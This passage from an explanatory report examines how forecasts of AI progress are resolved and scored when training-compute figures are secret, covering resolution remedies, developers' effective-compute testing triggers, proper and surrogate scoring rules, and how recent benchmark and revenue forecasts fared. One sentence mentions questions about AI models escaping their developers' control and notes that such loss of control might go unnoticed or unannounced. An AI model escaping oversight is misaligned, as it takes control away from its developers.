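The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants, both experts and superforecasters, included a similar question about spending on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. If no authoritative source existed, a panel of experts would decide the answer. Hadshar reports that the median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts.

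The criteria included unreleased models, but the forecasters didn't highlight them when explaining their forecasts. Cotra expected the most expensive run to be an unreleased one, and Hadshar says it is unclear whether the forecasters disagreed, overlooked the possibility, or misunderstood the criteria. Cotra had guessed in 2020 that the most expensive unreleased run already cost two to eight times as much as the most expensive public one. Two panels that agreed about the public record could therefore give answers that differed by a factor of four if they chose opposite ends of that range.

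It isn't clear that any panel ever resolved the 2024 part of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* counts 38 of the tournament's 172 questions as resolved. The AI results it discusses cover three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, but not spending on compute. Epoch AI's estimates had already shown that the superforecasters' figure was too low, but an outside comparison doesn't resolve the question.

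The tournament also had a question about software, the other factor in effective compute. Participants forecast how much training efficiency in image classification would improve over AlexNet by 2024 and 2030. The reference was OpenAI's table of results, which had stood at 44-fold since May 2019. One team extrapolated the earlier trend and forecast 382-fold for 2024 and 9,768-fold for 2030. Others noticed that the table was rarely updated and that nobody seemed to be submitting entries, and they forecast much less. If a judge relied on the table alone and it never changed, the answer would be 44-fold even if efficiency had improved a thousandfold, and the low forecasters would win because they had studied how the table was maintained.

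The secrecy of training runs can't explain why Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) resolved Ambiguous. Its title mentions the compute used in the largest training run before 2030, but the question was what a person named Buck would predict about it. To resolve the question, Metaculus needed only Buck's prediction by late July 2020, when the training run could still have been ten years away.

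### How the choice of remedy changes a track record

Question writers have several ways to deal with a missing figure, and each one distorts the record differently.

The simplest way to resolve a question about compute is to name a single estimator. Everyone can look up the answer, and nobody has to argue about who is credible. The weakness is that the outcome then depends on the estimator's methods. If Epoch AI changed how it counts reinforcement learning, some questions could resolve differently even though no developer had done anything. A question writer can prevent this by using the estimate as it stands on a fixed date. But evidence about secretive developers tends to arrive late, so an early date leaves out some of the models that matter most.

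A question writer could instead accept only figures from developers. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates Epoch AI's figures into those reported by developers and those estimated by Epoch AI. It counts a figure as reported if a developer's report is one of the methods behind it, so some reported figures may still involve estimation. Requiring a developer's report would make outcomes more reliable but exclude most of the leading closed models.

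An expert panel can weigh evidence that doesn't fit a rule, such as a company's power supply or the price of its chips. *Long list of AI questions* proposes a "resolution council" for questions that would otherwise be too subjective to resolve. But forecasters have to guess who will sit on the council and how those members will think. The experts would probably start from Epoch AI's database as well, so a panel may be less independent of the named estimator than it appears.

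A question on Manifold, a prediction market site, combines several of these remedies. It is about the training compute of the first system to reach ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. The market resolves after the first credible report of the figure. If people disagree about what is credible, the market's creator may hold a one-week poll. If they disagree about how to estimate FLOP, the creator will follow Epoch AI's latest method as closely as is practical. These rules cover most disputes, but the first report may be the least accurate, and people who have bet on the answer could vote in the poll.

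The rule "no credible report means No" is attractive because it always produces an outcome, but it changes what people are forecasting. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a company will pass 10^27 FLOP, and thinks that if it does, there is a 40% chance of a credible report before the deadline. The right forecast is 38%. A reader who takes 38% as the probability that the company passes the threshold will think the forecaster doubts the company will pass it. The company can also cause a No resolution by not disclosing its compute.

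Some events tend to stay secret, so a No resolution is weak evidence that they didn't happen. For example, Metaculus has a group of questions on models getting out of their developers' control, and it resolved the one for 2026 as No. But a developer that lost control of a model might not know, or might not announce it.

Annulling questions about undisclosed models gives nobody points, but it still biases the record unless those questions are a random sample. They are not, because the largest runs tend to belong to the most secretive companies. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 questions about whether some model will pass a compute threshold. Developers publish figures for ten of the models, and five of those pass. The figures for the other ten stay secret, and nine of those pass. In total, 14 of the 20 models passed, which is 70%, so the forecaster was perfectly calibrated. If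 the platform annuls the questions about the ten secret models, the record shows 5 out of 10, or 50%. If it resolves them as No, the record shows 5 out of 20, or 25%. Under either rule, a good forecaster looks overconfident, and anyone who learned from this record would start forecasting too low.

Question writers can produce the same effect by never posting questions that are hard to resolve. The creator of Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a market based on the AI Futures Project's scenario, promised to avoid questions that nobody could resolve accurately, such as ones about what OpenAI has in secret. That is sensible for a market, but it means a scenario's record there covers only the predictions that can be checked publicly, and it's hard to see how the market could include the rest.

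Resolving to a range better reflects what the judge knows. If the central estimate for a model were 10^27 FLOP, the judge would declare that it took between 3.3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27. A yes-or-no question then resolves only if the whole range is on one side of the threshold. With Confident estimates, any central figure within a factor of three of the threshold leaves the question undecided. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it will cross that zone in about 16 months. With Likely estimates, the zone is 100-fold wide and crossing it takes almost three years. The largest run could easily stay inside the zone for the whole time that a one-year question is open.

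Question writers can respond by setting thresholds further apart. *Long list of AI questions* takes a similar approach when it defines a leading lab as one that, in the past two years, has done a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever. A threefold error rarely changes whether a company is within a factor of 100. The definition is less precise, though, since a lab whose largest run is 50 times smaller than the record still counts as leading.

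### When the company is the judge

None of the questions above uses effective compute itself. A few AI companies used it in rules for when to test their own models for dangerous abilities. Unlike a forecasting platform, a company knows its own training compute and can compare old and new methods by training models with each.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and also every three months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 required tests after any increase of more than twofold or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

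How often the multiples lead to a test depends on the software gain, so the multiples alone don't show how cautious a company is. The table shows how long a company would go between tests if it kept its training compute constant and only its software improved.

| Software gain per year | OpenAI, 2-fold | Anthropic, 4-fold | Google DeepMind, 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 24 months | 31 months |
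| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 4.3 months | 5.5 months |

The waiting time varies more than fivefold across Epoch AI's 80% interval for the software gain, but less than threefold between OpenAI's rule and Google DeepMind's. The three-month rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have limited the damage from a bad estimate, because they depended only on elapsed time.

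Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that a model would have taken without improvements in training techniques. It planned to track this through measures of capability such as prediction error on test text, which makes effective compute a capability score in other units. This is the same circularity as in the previous section, but it does less harm here because Anthropic only wants to notice when a model has changed enough to need new tests, not to show that compute predicts capability. Prediction error could still miss a change that matters. For example, further training could make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

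A trigger can also still work despite errors that would ruin a forecasting question. A company that isn't sure whether its new model is three or five times ahead can run the tests anyway, and the worst result is some wasted work. A forecasting platform has no similarly safe option, because wrongly resolving a question Yes is as bad as wrongly resolving it No. But the company pays for the tests and may be in a hurry to release the model, and outsiders can't check its figure.

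Developers have since dropped some of these multiples. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold rule with a plan to test its most powerful models regularly, and OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in April 2025. Anthropic kept the fourfold figure when it rewrote its policy in October 2024, but tied it to performance on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. That brought the trigger closer to the abilities Anthropic was worried about, but made it harder to calculate from the number of chips and hours of training.

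## Scoring forecasts, including those with uncertain outcomes

Statisticians designed the standard scoring rules for outcomes that everyone can observe. The rules need some adaptation when an event hasn't happened yet, and much more when it may have happened in secret.

### Three scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

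Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If the event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 80% to 99% raises the Brier score from 0.64 to 0.98 and the logarithmic score from 1.61 to 4.61. A forecast of 100% would make the logarithmic score infinite.

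*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Metaculus converts the logarithmic score into points with the formula 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A 90% forecast therefore scores 85 points if the event happens and −232 if it doesn't.

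The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to forecasts of numbers and dates. For every possible date, it takes the Brier score of the forecast that the event will have happened by then, and it adds these up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below x. The other term is 1 if the actual outcome y is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 25% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030, and it arrives in 2028. In yearly steps, the calculation is:

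| By the end of | Forecast probability | Had it happened? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 2028 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 2029 | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 |
| 2030 | 100% | Yes | 0 |

The CRPS is 0.375 years. Someone who had named 2030 with certainty would score 2 years, the size of their error. Because the score has the same units as the forecast, it makes sense to score compute forecasts in OOMs. In plain FLOP, one error about a very large run would outweigh all the other errors.

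All three rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, if a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can change only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% but a better (lower) score of 0.30 for saying 100%. Under the Brier score, saying 70% has the better expected score, 0.21 against 0.30.

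Two proper rules can still rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that even unlimited data won't remove the difference. For example, if a type of event happens 90% of the time, a forecaster who always says 99.9% gets a better average Brier score than one who always says 70% (0.10 against 0.13, where lower is better), but a worse average logarithmic score (0.69 against 0.44, where lower is also better). An evaluator should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

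### Calibration and the number of questions

To check calibration, an evaluator groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares each group's probability with the share of its predicted events that happened. This table shows an invented record of 60 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 40% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
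| 70% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The forecaster looks overconfident at 70%, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get 11 or fewer out of 20 about 11% of the time.

Calibration is also only part of accuracy. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

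Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the shares, which is 0.011 in the table. Refinement is how widely the groups' shares differ from the overall share of 43%, here 0.065. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share and is 0.246. The Brier score is therefore 0.011 − 0.065 + 0.246 = 0.192. Someone who said 43% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.246, which is worse. When Bosse and colleagues tested AI models on 1,499 questions, GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but had a worse Brier score, because it was less able to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

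They also note that distinguishing a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many questions. If the true probability is 70%, the better forecaster's expected advantage is only 0.01 per question. With a dozen independent questions, the worse forecaster comes out ahead 28% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes roughly 230 questions.

Questions about AI progress are rarely independent. Whether a training run passes 10^27 FLOP, whether a model saturates some benchmark and whether AI revenue doubles all depend partly on how fast the whole field is moving. If ρ is the average correlation between the outcomes of *n* questions, they contain about as much information on calibration as this many independent ones:

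n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twelve questions whose outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information about calibration as 1.8 independent questions. If a forecaster correctly gives each question a 70% chance, the share of events that happen will typically differ from 70% by 34 percentage points, compared with 13 points for twelve independent questions. In the extreme case, all twelve events happen if progress is fast and none happen if it is slow. The same forecaster would then score either 12 out of 12 or 0 out of 12, and would look badly calibrated either way.

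### Dates that haven't arrived

If a forecaster says that a capability will probably arrive around 2035, one way to evaluate the forecast sooner is to ask for the probability that the capability will have arrived by each of several fixed dates. Each question then resolves on its date. In the example above, if the capability still hadn't arrived at the end of 2028, the forecaster would have scored 0.0625 for 2027 and 0.25 for 2028, or 0.31 in total. A rival who had given 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2028 would have scored 0.05 in total. Because these yearly questions overlap heavily, an evaluator should count them as one forecast when checking calibration.

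An evaluator can also treat the date as censored, meaning it is known only to be later than some cut-off. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses a version of the CRPS that replaces every temperature below a threshold with the threshold, in both the forecasts and the observations, so only temperatures above the threshold affect the score. For dates, the evaluator would instead replace every date after the cut-off with the cut-off. In yearly steps, this gives the same 0.31 as adding up the scores for the separate questions. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to dates after the cut-off. With a cut-off at the end of 2028, that was 50% for the first forecaster and 80% for the rival, so their scores are 0.69 and 0.22.

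A cut-off is also useful when a forecaster thinks the event may never happen. If a forecast includes a 10% chance of "never" and the event does happen, the squared difference stays at 0.01 or more in every later year, so the full CRPS is infinite. However, a score with a cut-off ignores everything beyond it. If the cut-off is 2028, two forecasters who agree about the years up to then get the same score even if one expects the capability in 2030 and the other in 2090.

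The evaluator has to choose the cut-off and the list of capabilities without looking at the outcomes. If someone in 2028 scores only forecasts about capabilities that have already arrived, a forecaster who always predicted early arrival will do very well, because the list leaves out all the capabilities that this forecaster wrongly expected by then. Meteorologists call this the forecaster's dilemma. The heat study avoids it by setting its thresholds from earlier temperature records instead of picking out the heatwaves that occurred.

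None of this works for a forecast that gives only a single most likely scenario. Suppose a scenario has 20 steps and its authors think each is 90% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has a probability of 12%, so the authors expect at least one step to fail. If an evaluator treats each step as a 100% forecast, one failure produces an infinite logarithmic score. Using 90% would be fairer, but the evaluator can't do that unless the authors published the number.

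Even a single date is ambiguous, because it could be the forecaster's most likely year or their median year. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to 2027, 15% to each of the next three years, and 25% to later dates. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. If the capability arrives in 2029, a reader who remembers only "2027" will think the forecast was two years off, even though it arrived in the median year.

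### Scoring against a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that someone will train a model on 10^27 FLOP by a certain date. The date passes, no developer publishes a figure, and the evidence leaves a 60% chance that it happened. The Brier score is 0.04 if the judge resolves the question Yes and 0.64 if the judge resolves it No. The judge could annul the question, but could also calculate the expected score:

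0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28

In general, if the evidence gives a probability π that the event happened, the expected Brier score is:

(p − π)² + π(1 − π)

For this forecaster, (p − π)² is 0.04 and π(1 − π) is 0.24. The 0.24 is the same for every forecaster on the question, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The judge could leave it out and score the forecasts as if the outcome were 0.6. But it matters when comparing scores across questions, because no forecast on this question can score below 0.24.

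*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) develops this approach for weather data. The method averages a forecast's score over the possible states of the true weather, weighted by their probabilities given an imperfect measurement. If these probabilities are correct, the average score over many forecasts is the same as it would have been with perfect measurements, and individual scores vary less. To calculate the probabilities, the evaluator needs to know how the measurements err and how common each kind of weather is. For a secret training run, the evaluator would need the typical error of outside compute estimates and a prior probability that such a run took place, which is itself a forecast of the kind under evaluation.

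This method can also be unfair to anyone who knows more than the judge. An employee who knows that no developer reached 10^27 FLOP should forecast 0%, but that would score 0.60, while a forecast of 60% would get a better score of 0.24. Forecasters do best by predicting what the judge will believe, so the method is safe only if their forecasts contain no information about the outcome that the judge lacks.

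### Correcting for known error rates

A judge who resolves uncertain questions as plain Yes or No will sometimes be wrong. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to resolve questions about the news and estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. A human expert checked 100 resolutions and found four mistakes, including two questions that the agents should have annulled. Some of the hardest questions required ruling out an event that the news would not have covered. Questions about secret training runs are hard to resolve for the same reason.

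Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, identified two problems with using ordinary proper scoring rules when outcomes are observed with error. Forecasters score best by predicting the observation instead of the truth, and scores can change just because the observations get better or worse. When forecasters give an 80% chance to runs that do pass a threshold, their average Brier score is 0.04 if judges detect all of those runs. If developers become more secretive and judges miss 30% of them, the average worsens to 0.22, although the forecasters are as good as before.

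*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains that errors in numerical outcomes similarly tend to make scoring rules favour more spread-out forecasts. Suppose a forecaster's honest 90% interval for a model's training compute is a factor of two either way, and the question resolves to an Epoch AI estimate whose own 90% interval is a factor of three either way. If both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an interval of a factor of 3.7 either way. A forecaster who did so would be well calibrated about Epoch AI's estimates but underconfident about the actual compute.

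If the judge's error rates are known, there is a formula that corrects for them. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, start from any strictly proper rule S. Let S(p, 1) be the score of forecast *p* if the event happened and S(p, 0) the score if it didn't. Let e₁ be the probability that the judge says No when the truth is Yes, and e₀ the probability that the judge says Yes when the truth is No. The corrected scores are:

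if the judge says Yes: [(1 − e₀) × S(p, 1) − e₁ × S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

if the judge says No: [(1 − e₁) × S(p, 0) − e₀ × S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

Suppose the judge misses 30% of the runs that pass the threshold and wrongly accepts 5% of those that don't. The 80% forecast then gets:

- (0.95 × 0.04 − 0.30 × 0.64) / 0.65 = −0.24 if the judge says Yes
- (0.70 × 0.64 − 0.05 × 0.04) / 0.65 = 0.69 if the judge says No

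A Brier score can't be negative when the resolution is correct, but the corrected scores can be, and they average to the score that a correct resolution would give. If the run happened, the judge says Yes 70% of the time, and the average is 0.7 × (−0.24) + 0.3 × 0.69, or 0.04. If it didn't happen, the average is 0.64. Forecasters therefore again get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. In the earlier example, where e₁ was 60% and e₀ was zero, a forecaster who was 95% sure did best by saying 38%. Under the corrected rule, the best forecast is 95%.

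The correction makes the variance 1/(1 − e₁ − e₀)² times that of ordinary scores based on the same resolutions. In this case the factor is 2.4, so an evaluator would need that many times more questions for the same precision. When the two error rates add up to 1, the judge's answer contains no information about the truth and the formula divides by zero.

For yes-or-no events scored with the Brier rule, Ferro's correction is the same formula rearranged. For numerical forecasts, he subtracts the expected effect of the measurement error. If the forecast follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the logarithmic score includes the squared miss divided by 2σ², and the correction subtracts the variance of the observation error from the squared miss before dividing. For example, if a forecast centred on 10^27 FLOP misses a Confident estimate by 0.4 OOMs, the squared miss is 0.16, and the correction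 subtracts about 0.08, the amount expected from error in the estimate alone.

These corrections require known error rates and a judge whose mistakes are independent of the forecast, given the truth. The independence assumption usually fails when the event is a number passing a threshold, as *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* points out. For example, a training run far above 10^27 FLOP is easy to recognise, so forecasters are confident and the judge is rarely wrong, but both struggle with a run barely above that threshold.

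For example, suppose that half of the runs that really passed were far above the threshold. Forecasters gave these runs a 95% chance of passing, and the judge missed 5% of them. The other half only just passed. Forecasters gave these a 55% chance, and the judge missed 45% of them. The judge's overall miss rate is therefore 25%. For simplicity, the judge never wrongly says Yes.

| Runs that passed | Average Brier score against the truth | Uncorrected | Corrected with the overall miss rate |
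|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the threshold | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Just above the threshold | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The correction doubles the size of the error in the score, from about 0.05 too high to about 0.10 too low. The corrected score makes an imperfect forecaster look perfect on these runs.

The heat study corrects for this by estimating separate error rates for different forecast probabilities. This removes the bias, but the scoring rule is no longer proper, presumably because forecasters could choose a probability with a more favourable correction. The study compared AI weather models with a conventional physics-based model, using two records of actual temperatures. Judged against one record, the AI models were better at forecasting extreme heat, but against the other they were about equal at moderate thresholds and worse at the highest ones. After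 the correction, the AI models were ahead on both records. The researchers could estimate how often the records disagreed using forecasts for more than 350,000 places on land, but there are only a few dozen training runs of the largest size, and developers haven't published the true figures for most of them.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, estimate error rates without knowing the true outcomes. They use other forecasters' answers as an imperfect substitute for the outcome, and work out how often those answers are wrong from how often one, two or three forecasters say Yes to the same question. In the later paper, Liu and colleagues tested the approach on 14 sets of human forecasts, and it reflected true accuracy better than other methods that don't use outcomes. It assumes that the questions are similar and that, given the truth, the forecasters'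 information is independent. Forecasters of training compute mostly read the same Epoch AI estimates. If an estimate is wrong, they will tend to be wrong together, and the method will overestimate their accuracy because they agree.

The Replication Markets project faced a milder version of the problem. Its participants forecast whether published studies would replicate, but researchers could repeat only a small fraction of the studies. The project tested surrogate scoring for the rest, and *Replication Markets* (2020) describes finding a substitute outcome with known error rates as the remaining challenge. Researchers could at least check a substitute against some replications. For training compute, the nearest equivalent is to compare outside estimates with the figures that some developers disclose. Secretive developers mostly don't disclose these figures, so the error rates may not apply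 to them.

### Which part of the forecast was wrong

A score shows how far off a forecast was but not why. If a capability arrives earlier than a compute-based forecast predicted, the forecaster may have underestimated growth in compute or software efficiency, or overestimated the effective compute the capability required.

Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2024 thought a capability was six OOMs of effective compute away. They expected compute and software each to grow by half an OOM a year, so they forecast that the capability would arrive at the start of 2030. It arrives at the start of 2028 instead. Each of the last three rows gives an explanation that exactly accounts for the early arrival.

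| | Distance in OOMs | Compute growth per year | Software growth per year | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Compute grew faster | 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Software improved faster | 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 |
| The capability required less | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

Published figures showing that developers' training compute had grown by 0.5 OOMs a year would rule out the row with faster compute. The other two explanations would remain plausible. Epoch AI's best guess for software gains is one OOM a year, and half an OOM is well inside its interval. A hundredfold error in the requirement is small compared with the 13 OOMs between Cotra's lowest and highest hypotheses.

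The choice of explanation affects the next forecast. If a second capability requires three OOMs more than the first, it should arrive two years after the first if software improved faster than expected, and three years after if the first capability required less than expected.

Observing more capabilities arrive doesn't solve the problem, because each one adds an unknown requirement along with a new date. Doubling both the assumed distance to every capability and the assumed growth rate of effective compute leaves all the dates unchanged. Researchers can therefore use arrival dates to estimate the relative distances between capabilities, but they can't express those distances in OOMs without measuring software efficiency independently.

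Even when all the numbers are correct, there may be no unique way to divide the error between causes. Crox's two changes to Davidson's model, faster growth and a lower requirement, together brought full automation forward by about 11 years. On its own, faster growth brought it forward by about five years, and the lower requirement by about eight. An analyst who changes the growth rate first will therefore attribute about five of the 11 years to growth and six to the requirement, while one who starts with the requirement will attribute about eight to the requirement and three to growth.

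## How capability forecasts fared when no compute figure was needed

A judge can score a forecast of a capability milestone from published test results, without estimating compute. Since 2022 several groups have collected such forecasts, and enough deadlines have passed to assess their accuracy.

### Benchmark scores

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Three were about scores on AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.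 The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress. The percentages mean little by themselves, because someone who divides the possible scores into ten equally likely ranges will give 10% to whatever happens. The gap between the groups is more informative, since they answered the same questions. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probability for all four together would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But the outcomes were strongly correlated, because all four depended on how fast language models improved.

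Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, where their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate but still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly. The rules' success therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

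One-year forecasts did better. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. The group was unusually confident in fast progress, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

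| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering (human reference = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

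The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. On Cybench, some respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test, so they were forecasting disclosure as well as capability.

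The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, underestimated progress much more. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd, a panel member who had expected faster progress than most of the others, still forecast a FrontierMath score of only 32% for the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that.

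The AI Digest respondents forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Most LEAP members forecast a lower score for a date a year later, even though they answered months after the AI Digest respondents. The choice of respondents evidently affected the forecasts more than how recent their information was.

In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, and Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. If OpenAI's solution counts, the panel's forecast has a fairly good Brier score of 0.16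 and Todd's has a much worse 0.86. The panel's score doesn't show how unlikely its experts thought such an early solution was, because it uses only their probability for 2040.

### Revenue and effects on society

The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained it, while 87% of their intervals for SWE-bench Verified contained the actual score.

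About half of this error came from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. A better estimate for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the baseline they saw, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the better estimate. If they had expected the same growth from $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $22 billion.

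Cotra, who came third in the survey, made a similar error. In the blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she overestimated most of the benchmark scores but forecast only $17 billion in revenue. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects were less consistent. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd considers that correct.

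### Events graded as hits and misses

Some forecasts concern events instead of numbers. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models in four areas. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions are weak evidence. The fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category, which shows that a question can become unanswerable even if it doesn't mention compute.

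The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. By 2026 it had graded 69 predictions, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. A partial hit got the direction right but failed a specific condition, for example by naming the wrong company. The success rate depends on how much credit partial hits get.

| Credit for a partial hit | All 69 predictions | The ten made in 2025 |
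|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 20% |
| Half | 57% | 45% |
| Full | 67% | 70% |

The forecasters grade their own predictions but publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can regrade them. Readers can't check calibration, because the predictions have no probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be impressive for events that each had a 20% chance and poor for events that each had an 80% chance.

Most of the misses were about timing. In 2023 the authors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. They graded this a miss in 2024, but it later came true. A hit-or-miss grade doesn't distinguish a prediction that comes true late from one that never does, though an evaluator of long-range forecasts would want to.

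### Whether the errors run one way

Most of the large errors were underestimates, especially of revenue and mathematics. Some one-year benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low, and public concern grew less than expected. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario also projected faster progress than occurred.

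Todd's review came out in October 2026 and covered many forecasts for the end of that year, so underestimates were easier to find than overestimates. A forecast of 32% is clearly too low if the score has already reached 94%, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. Todd's own median of $225 billion for revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The review's timing can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it could make the overall pattern look more one-sided than it is.

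The forecasts also cover a short period in which progress sped up. Todd attributes some of the errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. A forecaster who now doubled every estimate to correct for past caution would be assuming that progress will keep accelerating.

### How METR computes a time horizon

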